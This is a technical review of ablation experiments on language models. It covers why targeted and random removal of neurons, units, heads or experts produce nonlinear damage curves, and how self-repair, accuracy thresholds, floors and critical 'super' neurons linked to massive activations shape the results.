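Here the gap in points keeps widening up to 5%, while the ratio falls to a fifth of its starting value. The evidence for specialised neurons therefore looks strongest at 5% if judged only by the gap, and at 0.05% if judged only by the ratio. The last column helps to decide between them. Extending the set from 1% to 5% adds 14.0 points of damage within the domain and 10.4 points outside it. The added neurons do widen the gap, but most of the damage they cause is general. Han and colleagues similarly conclude that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking.

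Their measurements of overlap help explain the change. At 0.1%, two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6% (converted from the overlap index in the supplement and averaged over the six models). At 5%, tasks from the same domain share about 25% and tasks from different domains about 19%, whereas two random sets of that size would share only 5%. So a set of "language neurons" that covers 5% of the model contains many neurons that also rank highly for arithmetic or reasoning about emotions, and removing it damages those abilities too.

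It is less clear why the gap widens up to 5% in this experiment but shrinks in the one on grammar units. The ablation method is probably part of the reason. Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with the one it takes on a contrasting input. A neuron unrelated to the difference between the two inputs has nearly the same value on both, so replacing any number of such neurons changes almost nothing. Setting them to zero would remove whatever they were contributing. Counterfactual values also steer the model towards the wrong answer, which can push accuracy below chance and so leaves more room for the within-domain drop to grow. But the two studies also differ in model size and in the components removed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

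One example suggests that the damage depends on more than the replacement value. Han and colleagues zeroed the top 5% of MLP neurons for a domain in Qwen2.5 32B and asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. In the smaller models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, zeroing just 1% of units reduced the output to fragments. Zeroing a unit removes part of every contribution made to the residual stream so far, which may be why it does much more harm than zeroing a neuron. However, the example covers only one question to one model, and Han and colleagues chose 5% for the demonstration because the effects of smaller ablations were harder to see in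 a single answer.

### Simulated aphasia

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference between targeted and random damage grows over a range where one might expect it to start shrinking. The goal is to reproduce two language disorders that follow brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

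The researchers used two related models with different feed-forward blocks. OLMo is a dense model, which uses its whole feed-forward block for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. A component is one hidden dimension of a feed-forward block in OLMo and one expert in OLMoE. OLMoE has 1,024 experts in total, so removing 2% of them means removing about 20.

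To rank the components, Wang and colleagues trained copies of each model on transcripts of speech from people with one type of aphasia, using 313 samples for Broca's and 63 for Wernicke's. They scored each component by how strongly this training affected its weights. They then damaged the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of components in the original model. In the main experiment, they did this by overwriting the components' weights with random numbers. This is not strictly an ablation, because the damaged components still produce output, but it plays the same role. They measured the result with the text-based parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score from 0 to 100.

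Scores fell as the fraction removed grew, whether the damage was targeted or random. Targeted damage lowered scores more at every fraction, and the difference was greatest at the largest fractions, where randomly damaged models still scored fairly well. The clinical cut-off adds little information because the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82 and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so a loss of about one point would be enough for a diagnosis.

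This result doesn't contradict the one for grammar units, because the experiment stops at 2%. In both studies, the gap between targeted and random ablation could widen up to some fraction above 1% and then close. The ranking method may also favour the targeted sets in OLMoE. An expert gets no training signal from a token unless the router selects it, so the score tends to be higher for experts that are used often. Random sets include many experts that the router seldom selects. With 8 experts active in each of 16 layers, a token passes through 128 experts, and removing a random 2% would affect between two and three of them on average. A targeted set of the same size could affect many more. Comparing it with random experts that are used equally often would show how much of the gap comes from frequency of use.

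In the dense model, damaging the components linked to Broca's aphasia had an increasingly similar effect to damaging those linked to Wernicke's aphasia, and the scores converged at a low level. In the mixture-of-experts model, damaging the Wernicke experts lowered the score faster, and the gap between the two types widened at around 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dense model spreads the two functions over shared components, while the mixture-of-experts model keeps them more separate.

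Their separate test with BLiMP supports this reading, since the Broca and Wernicke components of the dense model mattered for nearly the same grammatical phenomena. But two curves can also meet because both models are too damaged to produce good answers of any kind. A difference in total score does not prove that the experts are specialised either, because one set may be more important overall. A crossover, in which removing one set does more harm to speech and removing the other does more harm to comprehension, would be better evidence. At 2%, the dense model has a clear gap between targeted and random damage but almost none between the two targeted sets, so the targeted components matter a great deal but not for one type of aphasia in particular.

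Wang and colleagues chose 2% after testing fractions from 0.5% to 10%. They checked whether the selected components remained important for the same grammatical phenomena, and found little change between 1% and 5%. As in the study of grammar units, the effect of removing the components could still change over that range.

### A verdict that changes between 1% and 2%

In a test of theory of mind, raising the ablated fraction from 1% to 2% changed the result for some models. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by comparing ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. They zeroed the top 1% of units in ten models, then repeated the experiment with 2%. They tested the models on ToMi, a set of 620 short stories in which someone moves an object. The model must choose between two places where a character might think the object is. In 231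 stories the character was absent during the move and has a false belief, and in the other 389 the character was present and has a true one. The score averages the accuracy on the two types, so guessing gives 50%.

The table shows the gap between the targeted and the random drop. A negative number means that removing random units did more harm.

| Model | Intact score | Gap at 1% | Gap at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
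| Phi-3.5 Mini | 68.5 | −0.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.0 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 72.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 48.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.7 | 0.4 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.6 | −13.3 | −7.3 |

With this number of questions, sampling error can shift a score by about two points, so many of these gaps mean little. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Falcon 7B were close to 50% before the researchers removed anything, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. The average gap over the ten models is only 0.2 points at 1% and 1.1 points at 2%.

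The choice of fraction can reverse the conclusion for an individual model. AlKhamissi and colleagues name Phi-3.5 Mini as a model in which they could not find specialised theory-of-mind units. The results at 1% are consistent with this, as the model scores 58.1% without the selected units and 57.3% without random ones. At 2% the scores are 52.5% and 59.9%, the second-largest gap in the table. About a third of the change in the gap comes from the control score, which is higher at 2% than at 1%.

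The separate scores for the two types of story make the result at 2% less convincing. Intact, Phi-3.5 answers 50.6% of the false-belief questions and 86.4% of the true-belief questions correctly. Without the top 2% of units, it scores 7.4% and 97.7%. A model that always named the object's actual location would score 0% and 100%. Phi-3.5 may have lost the ability to represent a mistaken belief, or it may just have become more likely to name the actual location. Removing random units shifts the scores in the same direction but less far, to 27.7% and 92.0%.

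In Qwen2.5 3B, removing units at random did more damage than removing the ones the localiser selected. At 1%, random removal lowered the score by 17.1 points and selected removal lowered it by 3.8. At 2%, the drops were 15.6 and 8.2. Removing the selected 2%, supposedly the model's top theory-of-mind units, raised its score on false-belief questions from 81.8% to 87.5% but lowered its score on true-belief questions from 59.4% to 37.3%. In the larger Qwen2.5 7B, neither ablation had much effect at 1%. At 2%, removing the selected units still did no harm, but random removal lowered the score by 10.2 points.

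Each random score averages only three draws, so one unlucky draw could explain much of these reversals. Jamaa and colleagues later used 15 draws per model, though only at 1%. The localiser, which used twenty stories, may have contributed as much to the reversals as the control. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used four sets of localiser material with 100 new items for each condition, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgement. With this larger collection, they found evidence that the selected units contribute causally to theory of mind. A negative result at 1% in the earlier study may therefore mean that the fraction was too small, that the control was too noisy, or that the localiser ranked the wrong units highest.

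## Why is the loss of accuracy not proportional to the number of components removed?

Accuracy does not fall in a straight line as components are removed, for three reasons. Components differ in importance, and researchers remove the most important ones first. The effect of removing one component depends on which others remain. Accuracy has a floor, and it records only which answer scored higher, not by how much. These causes bend the accuracy curve in different directions, which helps explain why GPT-2 Large's curve levels off early while Llama 2 13B's steepens until accuracy collapses.

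### Removal in order of importance

Suppose that removing component i always costs w(i) points, whatever else is missing. If the localiser ranks the components correctly, so that w(1) ≥ w(2) ≥ w(3) and so on, the targeted drop after k removals is

D_T(k) = w(1) + w(2) + … + w(k).

Each removal adds no more loss than the one before, so the curve can only level off. The ten-model average for language units fits this pattern, because the loss per unit removed fell at every step. A curve that steepens, like Llama 2 13B's, must have another cause, unless the localiser ranked some of the most damaging units too low.

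If the effects of removing components simply add up, the expected drop in accuracy from random removal is proportional to the number removed. A draw five times as large is five times as likely to include any given component, so the expected drop is also five times as large, however unequal the components are. The random control therefore tests whether effects add up. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study of grammar units, the drop from random removal grew from 1.68 points at 1% to 12.72 at 5%, when proportional growth would have given only 8.4. A few very influential units cannot explain the excess by themselves, because the chance of drawing any given one also grows only fivefold. The excess must come from interactions, the way accuracy is scored, or luck, since the control averaged only four draws.

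### Components that depend on one another

To allow for interactions, the drop from removing a set S can be written as

D(S) = sum of D(i) + sum of I(i, j) + sum of I(i, j, k) + …,

where the sums run over all single components, pairs, triples and larger groups in S. The pair term is I(i, j) = D(i, j) − D(i) − D(j), the damage from removing two components together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Each higher term is whatever the smaller ones leave unexplained. The expansion is therefore exact for any set, but it describes the damage without explaining it.

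Suppose components A and B can each do the same job alone, so removing either has no effect on accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 20 points. Then D(A) = D(B) = 0 and I(A, B) = 20. A researcher who tested one component at a time would find that neither matters. In a targeted ablation, accuracy stays flat until the second of the two is removed, then drops by 20 points. In a random ablation of a fraction f of the components, the chance of removing both is about f², so the expected drop is about 20f² points, which grows 25-fold as f rises from 1% to 5%. With three interchangeable components, it would grow 125-fold.

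Interactions can also make the combined loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If component A passes information to component B and the model needs both to answer correctly, removing either one lowers accuracy by 20 points, and removing both also lowers it by 20. The pair term is −20, because the separate losses add up to 40. The curve levels off because later removals disable parts of a pathway that has already stopped working.

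*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows redundancy in a small transformer trained to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, and the model then had to give the label of one of them. All eight heads in the model's second layer behave to some degree as induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current item and copy what followed it. The intact model was right 99.99% of the time. Removing any one head made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by one or two points. With only the strongest of the eight left, the model was about 98% accurate, as it was with only the other seven.

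*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured an interaction between two groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the names task. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads and three heads that write the correct name into the output. The paper scored the model by the margin between the two names' logits, which are the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

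| Heads set to zero | Sum of their separate effects | Measured loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The loss from removing the two groups of heads together is 0.72 greater than the sum of the losses from removing each group alone, and this excess is over half of the total loss. For random sets of the same size, the losses were roughly additive, so the effect depends on which heads are removed as well as how many.

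Not all eight heads seem to be backups in this sense. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested the same heads with counterfactual ablation in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). The effect of removing one backup grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were removed. The effect hardly changed for three others, although they behave similarly to the main heads.

The same study found negative interactions between heads that form a chain, in all 36 pairs where one head detects the repeated name and the other uses that information. The largest negative interaction involved the whole model. Ablating the 26 heads that earlier work had linked to the task lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working, since removing them alone lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the 26 are gone, the others push the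 model towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the margin by 1.08. Removing more components can therefore move the score back towards that of the intact model.

No study can measure every interaction in a large set of components. Eleven heads form 55 pairs and 1,981 larger groups, and the 1,310 units that make up 1% of a Llama model form 857,395 pairs.

### Self-repair

Backups are one form of self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for a missing one within the same forward pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on another prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of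 the leading answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. The model partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers, but how much it made up varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it more than made up for the loss, so it did better without the head.

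Recent measurements suggest that larger models repair less of the loss from ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used the names task on six Pythia models, which share the same training data. The study ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove a similar contribution from each model, about 0.8 logits, and measured how much of the loss reached the output. The last column is calculated from the other two.

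| Model | Contribution removed | Loss of margin at the output | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models lost nothing, and the two largest lost about two thirds of the contribution. Repair still matters at 12 billion parameters, where the loss rose from 0.58 to 1.02 when Gupta and colleagues held the main compensating heads at their normal outputs. If the trend holds for other tasks, a small model's damage curve should start flatter than a large model's. So far the evidence covers one narrow task, and 12 billion parameters is small for a current model.

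Self-repair does not bend the curve just by existing. If the model always restored 70% of what it lost, the curve would still be a straight line, only with 30% of the slope. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give evidence for this kind of steady response in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true. In each model, the researchers took the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict and varied their signal in steps. They described the contribution of each downstream component as

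E = b + gλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it takes its value from the opposite statement. For 68 of the 81 components they tested, g was reliably different from zero, and in 52 cases it was negative, so the component supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. With b = 2 and g = −2, for example, a component contributes 0 normally, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 2 at λ = 0. It looks like a dormant backup that wakes up after the ablation, but it was responding in proportion all along.

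On this account, the curve steepens only when the compensation runs out. This can happen because the ablation reaches the compensating components themselves, as when Gong and colleagues removed all 11 heads, or because those components can't compensate any further. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found heads that suppress the name the model is about to predict, which normally lowers the margin by 0.41 logits. Ablating ten retrieval heads reduced this effect by 0.32 logits, so the suppressing heads can offset at most another 0.09 unless they start to support the answer.

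### How normalisation rescales what remains

Part of self-repair involves no other component. Before each attention or MLP block, and again before the final output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. (Some versions also subtract the average first.) If an ablation shortens the vector, S falls to S′, and everything that remains grows by the factor r = S/S′. For a head in the last layer with a direct effect d on the correct token's logit, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change in that logit becomes

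change = (r − 1) × logit − r × d,

if the ablation reduces the head's effect to zero. Take a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and r = 1.02. The change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling has made up for more than a third of the loss. With r = 1.06 the logit rises by 0.07, although the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises with zero ablation, which shortens the vector most reliably.

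They estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but treated the figure as a rough guide. The newer studies found much smaller effects. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling, and Gupta and colleagues found that it restored at most 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL. One likely reason is that both measured the difference between competing answers. Rescaling adds (r − 1) times the quantity measured, and a difference between two logits is usually much smaller than the logit of the correct token.

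The final rescaling may not affect accuracy. It multiplies the logits of both answers by nearly the same positive number, so it cannot change which is higher when each answer is a single token. Rescaling inside the network can change which answer is higher, because it changes the input to later blocks. This effect is small for units of ordinary size. Zeroing a random 5% of equally large coordinates at one layer shortens the vector by 2.5%, so rescaling enlarges the remaining coordinates by 2.6%. The effect is much greater if the ablation removes one of a few very large coordinates.

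### Accuracy as a threshold

On BLiMP, the margin is the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the other one, and any margin above zero counts as a correct answer. A simple model shows what this cut-off does to the damage curve. Suppose that the margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that an ablation lowers every margin by s. Then

accuracy = Φ((μ − s) / σ),

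where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. This is an illustration, not a fitted result. Real margins may form separate clusters, for instance because some grammatical rules are much easier than others.

For an intact accuracy of 98%, the mean is 2.05 standard deviations above zero. For 84% it is 0.99. Equal shifts then have these effects:

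| Intact accuracy | Size of each shift | Accuracy after 1, 2 and 3 shifts | Points lost at each shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.5σ | 94.0%, 85.4%, 71.0% | 4.0, 8.6, 14.4 |
| 84% | 0.25σ | 77.2%, 69.0%, 59.7% | 6.8, 8.2, 9.3 |

When a model starts at 98% accuracy, the third step of damage lowers accuracy more than three times as much as the first, even though the steps are equal, because more items then lie just above the threshold. From 84%, the curve is almost straight. Comparing drops between models with different intact scores can therefore be misleading, because damage of half a standard deviation lowers accuracy by 4 points from 98% but by about 15 from 84%.

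The threshold can produce what looks like an interaction. Suppose a model scores 98%, and removing either of two unrelated components lowers its margin by 0.5σ. Removing one lowers accuracy by 4.0 points and removing both lowers it by 12.6, so the pair term is 4.6 points even though neither component compensates for the other. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a 2026 study of attention heads, calls non-additivity "the signature of redundancy", but that inference is unsafe when the effect is measured in accuracy. The results of Singh and colleagues may be an example, since they describe their induction heads as additive. If each head adds to the same margin and the intact margin is far larger than necessary, the model can lose any one of them without making many more mistakes.

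An ablation can also lower accuracy without lowering the average margin. If it raises some margins and lowers others at random, with a standard deviation of τ, the formula becomes

accuracy = Φ((μ − s) / √(σ² + τ²)).

With s = 0 and τ = σ, accuracy falls from 98% to 92.7%. The noise raises the margin on as many items as it lowers, but nearly all the items with raised margins were already right. Adding the same amount of variance twice more lowers accuracy to 88.2% and then 84.8%. The losses are 5.3, 4.5 and 3.4 points, so each addition of noise reduces accuracy by less than the one before, whereas repeated equal shifts would reduce it by increasing amounts over this range. Accuracy stays above 50% however much noise is added, as long as the average margin is positive.

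The threshold can explain the excess damage from random grammar-unit ablation only if the intact score is high enough. If a model starts at 80% and a shift lowers accuracy by 1.68 points, a shift five times as large lowers it by about 9 points, well short of the measured 12.72. The shift alone would cause a drop that large only if the intact score were near 95%. Noise makes the fit worse, because from 80% it would produce a curve that levels off.

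### The floor

The threshold model with a pure shift lets accuracy fall to zero, but a model that has lost an ability usually ends up guessing. If c is the score from guessing, A(0) the intact accuracy and q the share of the ability that remains,

accuracy = c + q × (A(0) − c).

Suppose that an intact model scores 82% on BLiMP, where chance is 50%, and that each step of the ablation destroys half of the remaining ability above chance. Accuracy falls to 66%, 58% and 54%, with losses of 16, 8 and 4 points. Each step does the same proportional damage, but the shrinking losses make the later components look less important. The gap between targeted and random ablation also closes, because accuracy under targeted ablation levels off near chance while accuracy under random ablation keeps falling.

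An average score can level off well above 50% for the same reason. If half of the 67 BLiMP phenomena have fallen to 50% and the other half are still at 82%, the average is 66%, but only the second half can show further loss. GPT-2 Large scored 66.1% after losing 1% of its units, so some of its flattening could come from phenomena that had already fallen to 50%. Scores for the individual phenomena would show whether it does.

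The accuracy floor can be higher than the score from guessing among all possible answers. The character-labelling task has five possible labels, so guessing among them gives 20%. Early in training, however, Singh and colleagues' model reached 50% by dividing its probability between the two labels shown in the sequence. An ablation that destroyed only the model's ability to match characters would probably leave accuracy at 50%, and a researcher who expected 20% might conclude that much of that ability had survived.

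### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Targeted curve | Average random curve | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in order of importance | Levels off from the start | Straight | Remove lower-ranked components from an intact model |
| Redundancy | Flat, then steep | Steepens | Compare joint and separate effects on the margin |
| Chains | Levels off | Levels off | Compare joint and separate effects on the margin |
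| Threshold | Steepens from a high intact score, nearly straight from a moderate one | The same, but noise flattens it | Record the margin of every item |
| Floor | Levels off near guessing | Levels off at a larger fraction | Check whether margins still change after accuracy stops falling |

Four points on an accuracy curve cannot distinguish these causes, because several of them can produce the same shape and they can cancel one another. Llama 3.1 8B's nearly straight curve might result from components having equal effects, or from a ranking that flattens the curve and redundancy that steepens it, with the two offsetting each other.

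The most direct evidence would come from removing many different subsets and recording a continuous score. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) did this with ten rows of feed-forward weights in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA. Two of the rows had weak effects separately, but ablating them together raised the transformer's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.04. The study then disturbed different combinations of the ten rows and tried to predict the damage from held-out combinations. A statistical model that gave each row a fixed effect explained 52% of the variation. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 89%. With thousands of units, a researcher would have to group them first or test only the pairs that seem likely to interact.

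Even without such data, the margin model can be used to test a cause roughly. Llama 2 13B scored 74.8% on BLiMP after losing its top 512 units and 51.2% after losing the next 512. In the margin model, the second drop corresponds to a shift of 0.64 standard deviations. If removing the first 512 units had caused an equal shift, the intact model would have scored about 90%, above the 88.6% agreement of individual human raters and well above the 81.9% scored by the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The threshold alone is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse. More likely, the second group of units interacted with the first or contained something more damaging than anything ranked above it.

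## Why can a handful of neurons disable a whole model?

The smallest targeted ablation of language units removes 0.125% of units, which is between 46 and 256 depending on the model. Removing a much smaller set can be far more damaging. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found sets of 3 to 45 neurons whose removal badly damages the model's predictions on ordinary text. If a larger ablation happens to include such a set, the result can look like the loss of one ability even though the whole model has broken.

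### Finding the critical neurons

The search needs only one short text. Qin and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, add random noise to the embeddings of the text's tokens 100 times and measure how much each neuron's activation changes:

importance of s = average of |activation of s without noise − activation of s with noise|.

They rank the neurons by this score and set the top one to zero, then the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity reaches ten times its normal value. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next token about as badly as if it were choosing at random among 10 equally likely ones. In a 70-billion-parameter model, passages of different kinds and in five languages all led to the same neurons, as long as the passages had more than ten tokens.

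The table shows eight of the 21 models, with perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1,480,000 |
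| Gemma 7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma 2B | 9 | 12.58 | 2.36 × 10¹⁶ |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 13 | 8.46 | 2,670,000 |

The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Without the seven neurons, Llama 3.3's perplexity is 30 times that, so it is confidently predicting wrong tokens. When Qin and colleagues asked it for the capital of France, it printed a row of backslashes. The three largest models in the table scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which ranged from mathematics to factual questions.

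Not every model is this fragile. In Qwen2.5 32B, removing 45 neurons raised perplexity only to 101, and removing even the top 1,000 did not raise it a hundredfold.

Qin and colleagues use "neuron" in an unusual way. Most of their critical neurons are outputs of the last matrix in a feed-forward block, so each of these is one coordinate of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Such a coordinate is different from an MLP neuron, and also from a unit, which includes what earlier layers have added.

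The paper gives the five critical neurons of Llama 3 8B as 2.21 in every hundred million, which implies a total of 226 million neurons. But the model has only 131,072 units and 458,752 MLP neurons, so the total may count each activation again at every token position. Five out of 131,072 would be 0.004%, still only about a thirtieth of 0.125%.

The critical neurons seem to form during pretraining. Zeroing the same seven neurons as in Llama 3.3 raised the perplexity of Llama 3 70B, an older base model, from 4.35 to 33 million.

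### Three of the four do little

Qin and colleagues zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. The table gives the range of perplexities for each subset size.

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
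| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

A model's loss is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so it makes sense to add up effects on a logarithmic scale. In the smaller model, the changes in loss from removing each of the four neurons separately sum to 0.09. Removing all four together raises the loss by 11.4, about 125 times as much, which is an extreme case of redundancy.

The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shows the same threshold on a single question. When Qin and colleagues asked it for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with its first critical neuron removed and 46% with the first two removed. With all three removed, the probability was 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

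Qin and colleagues suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which the remaining members can partly compensate for a missing one. The subset results show that the neurons depend on one another, but not what they do. Another experiment, which multiplied the activations of Llama 3.3's seven neurons by a fixed factor, gives a clue. At half strength, perplexity rose only from 5.5 to 6.1. At 30% it reached 2,194, and at zero it reached 3.9 million. Reversing the sign of all seven raised it only to 25.8. If the neurons carried information about the text, reversing them should do at least as much harm as silencing them. Later layers seem to depend more on these values being large than on their sign.

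### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and super weights

Researchers have known for years that a few values inside transformers are far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four early models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found one to five outlier dimensions that dominated standard measures of similarity between tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

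In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are more extreme and affect fewer tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a few extremely large, nearly constant values at fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. In Llama 2 7B, they appear after the second layer's feed-forward block and persist until the last layer, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). Later in 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported "super weights", single parameters whose removal can cripple a model. Super weights are in the same output matrices as most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons.

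Large size alone does not make a component critical. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each coordinate in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the similarity measures did not have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions. Few layers follow an outlier in the last layers, so this result may not hold for early layers. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in two OLMo models, but found two other models in which zeroing the largest weights had no effect.

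Many explanations of why training produces this weakness start from attention. The weights that a head assigns to tokens must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. Much of it goes to an uninformative early token, which researchers call an attention sink. A massive activation could help keep that token harmless. When the model rescales the token's vector before each block, one huge coordinate causes all the others to shrink to almost nothing, so the rescaled vector is nearly the same in every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that massive activations work as implicit parameters, in effect constants that the model keeps in its activations instead of its weights.

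*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) looks for the cause in training. Gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights, pile up at an attention sink, a token that receives a large amount of attention, and the study argues that massive activations relieve this buildup. Weakening the gradients on the path through which attention passes information largely removed the massive activations but left the attention sinks. A model trained differently can therefore have sinks without massive activations, although a finished model that has massive activations may still depend on them.

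Researchers still disagree about how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the normalisation and weights of one layer, where they emerge abruptly. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and proposes a different mechanism.

These accounts may explain why Qin and colleagues' neurons matter so much. If the critical neurons in early layers produce the massive activations, zeroing them all removes a constant that every later layer relies on. This would explain why the same neurons are critical for every text and why their size matters more than their sign. It would not obviously explain the critical neurons in the last layers. Qin and colleagues leave the link with attention sinks to future research.

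They also argue that the critical neurons are not just outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at 16, 32 and 64 bits of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not huge activations, which would have the same effect at any precision. Their comparison with other ways of ranking neurons is better evidence. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations did far less damage than zeroing the few critical neurons.

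### A handful of units with one job

A very small set of neurons can also support one ability. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) studied LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with 1,300 units each. LSTMs are an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The test used Italian sentences such as "Il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("The boy near the mother is pretty"), where the adjective must be masculine to match "bambino", even though the feminine noun "madre" comes in between.

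Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each unit separately, ranked the units by the damage, and then removed the top-ranked ones together. They did this in 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the noun in between had the other gender, removing three units, or 0.23% of the total, reduced average performance to 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones, where chance is 0.5.

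In an earlier network trained on English, zeroing either of two units pushed accuracy on long-distance number agreement towards chance, one only for singular subjects and the other only for plural ones. Short-distance agreement survived because other units track the most recent noun. These two units had specific effects, whereas removing Qin and colleagues' sets of neurons disables every ability at once.

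The LSTM units are also much easier to find. Removing just one unit sharply reduced performance, so a search that tested units one at a time could find it. The same search would barely detect the four critical neurons in the small Llama models.

Transformers may have less need for such units. An LSTM has to hold the subject's gender in memory until it reaches the adjective, while a transformer can use attention to retrieve the gender from the subject.

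### A language network or a broken model?

AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret the damage from ablating their selected units as evidence of a language network. Hanna and colleagues suggest instead that a localiser that looks for differences in activation may pick some coordinates simply because their values are large, up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Merely storing these outliers less precisely can be disastrous for a model, so zeroing them could wreck it even if they had no special connection with language.

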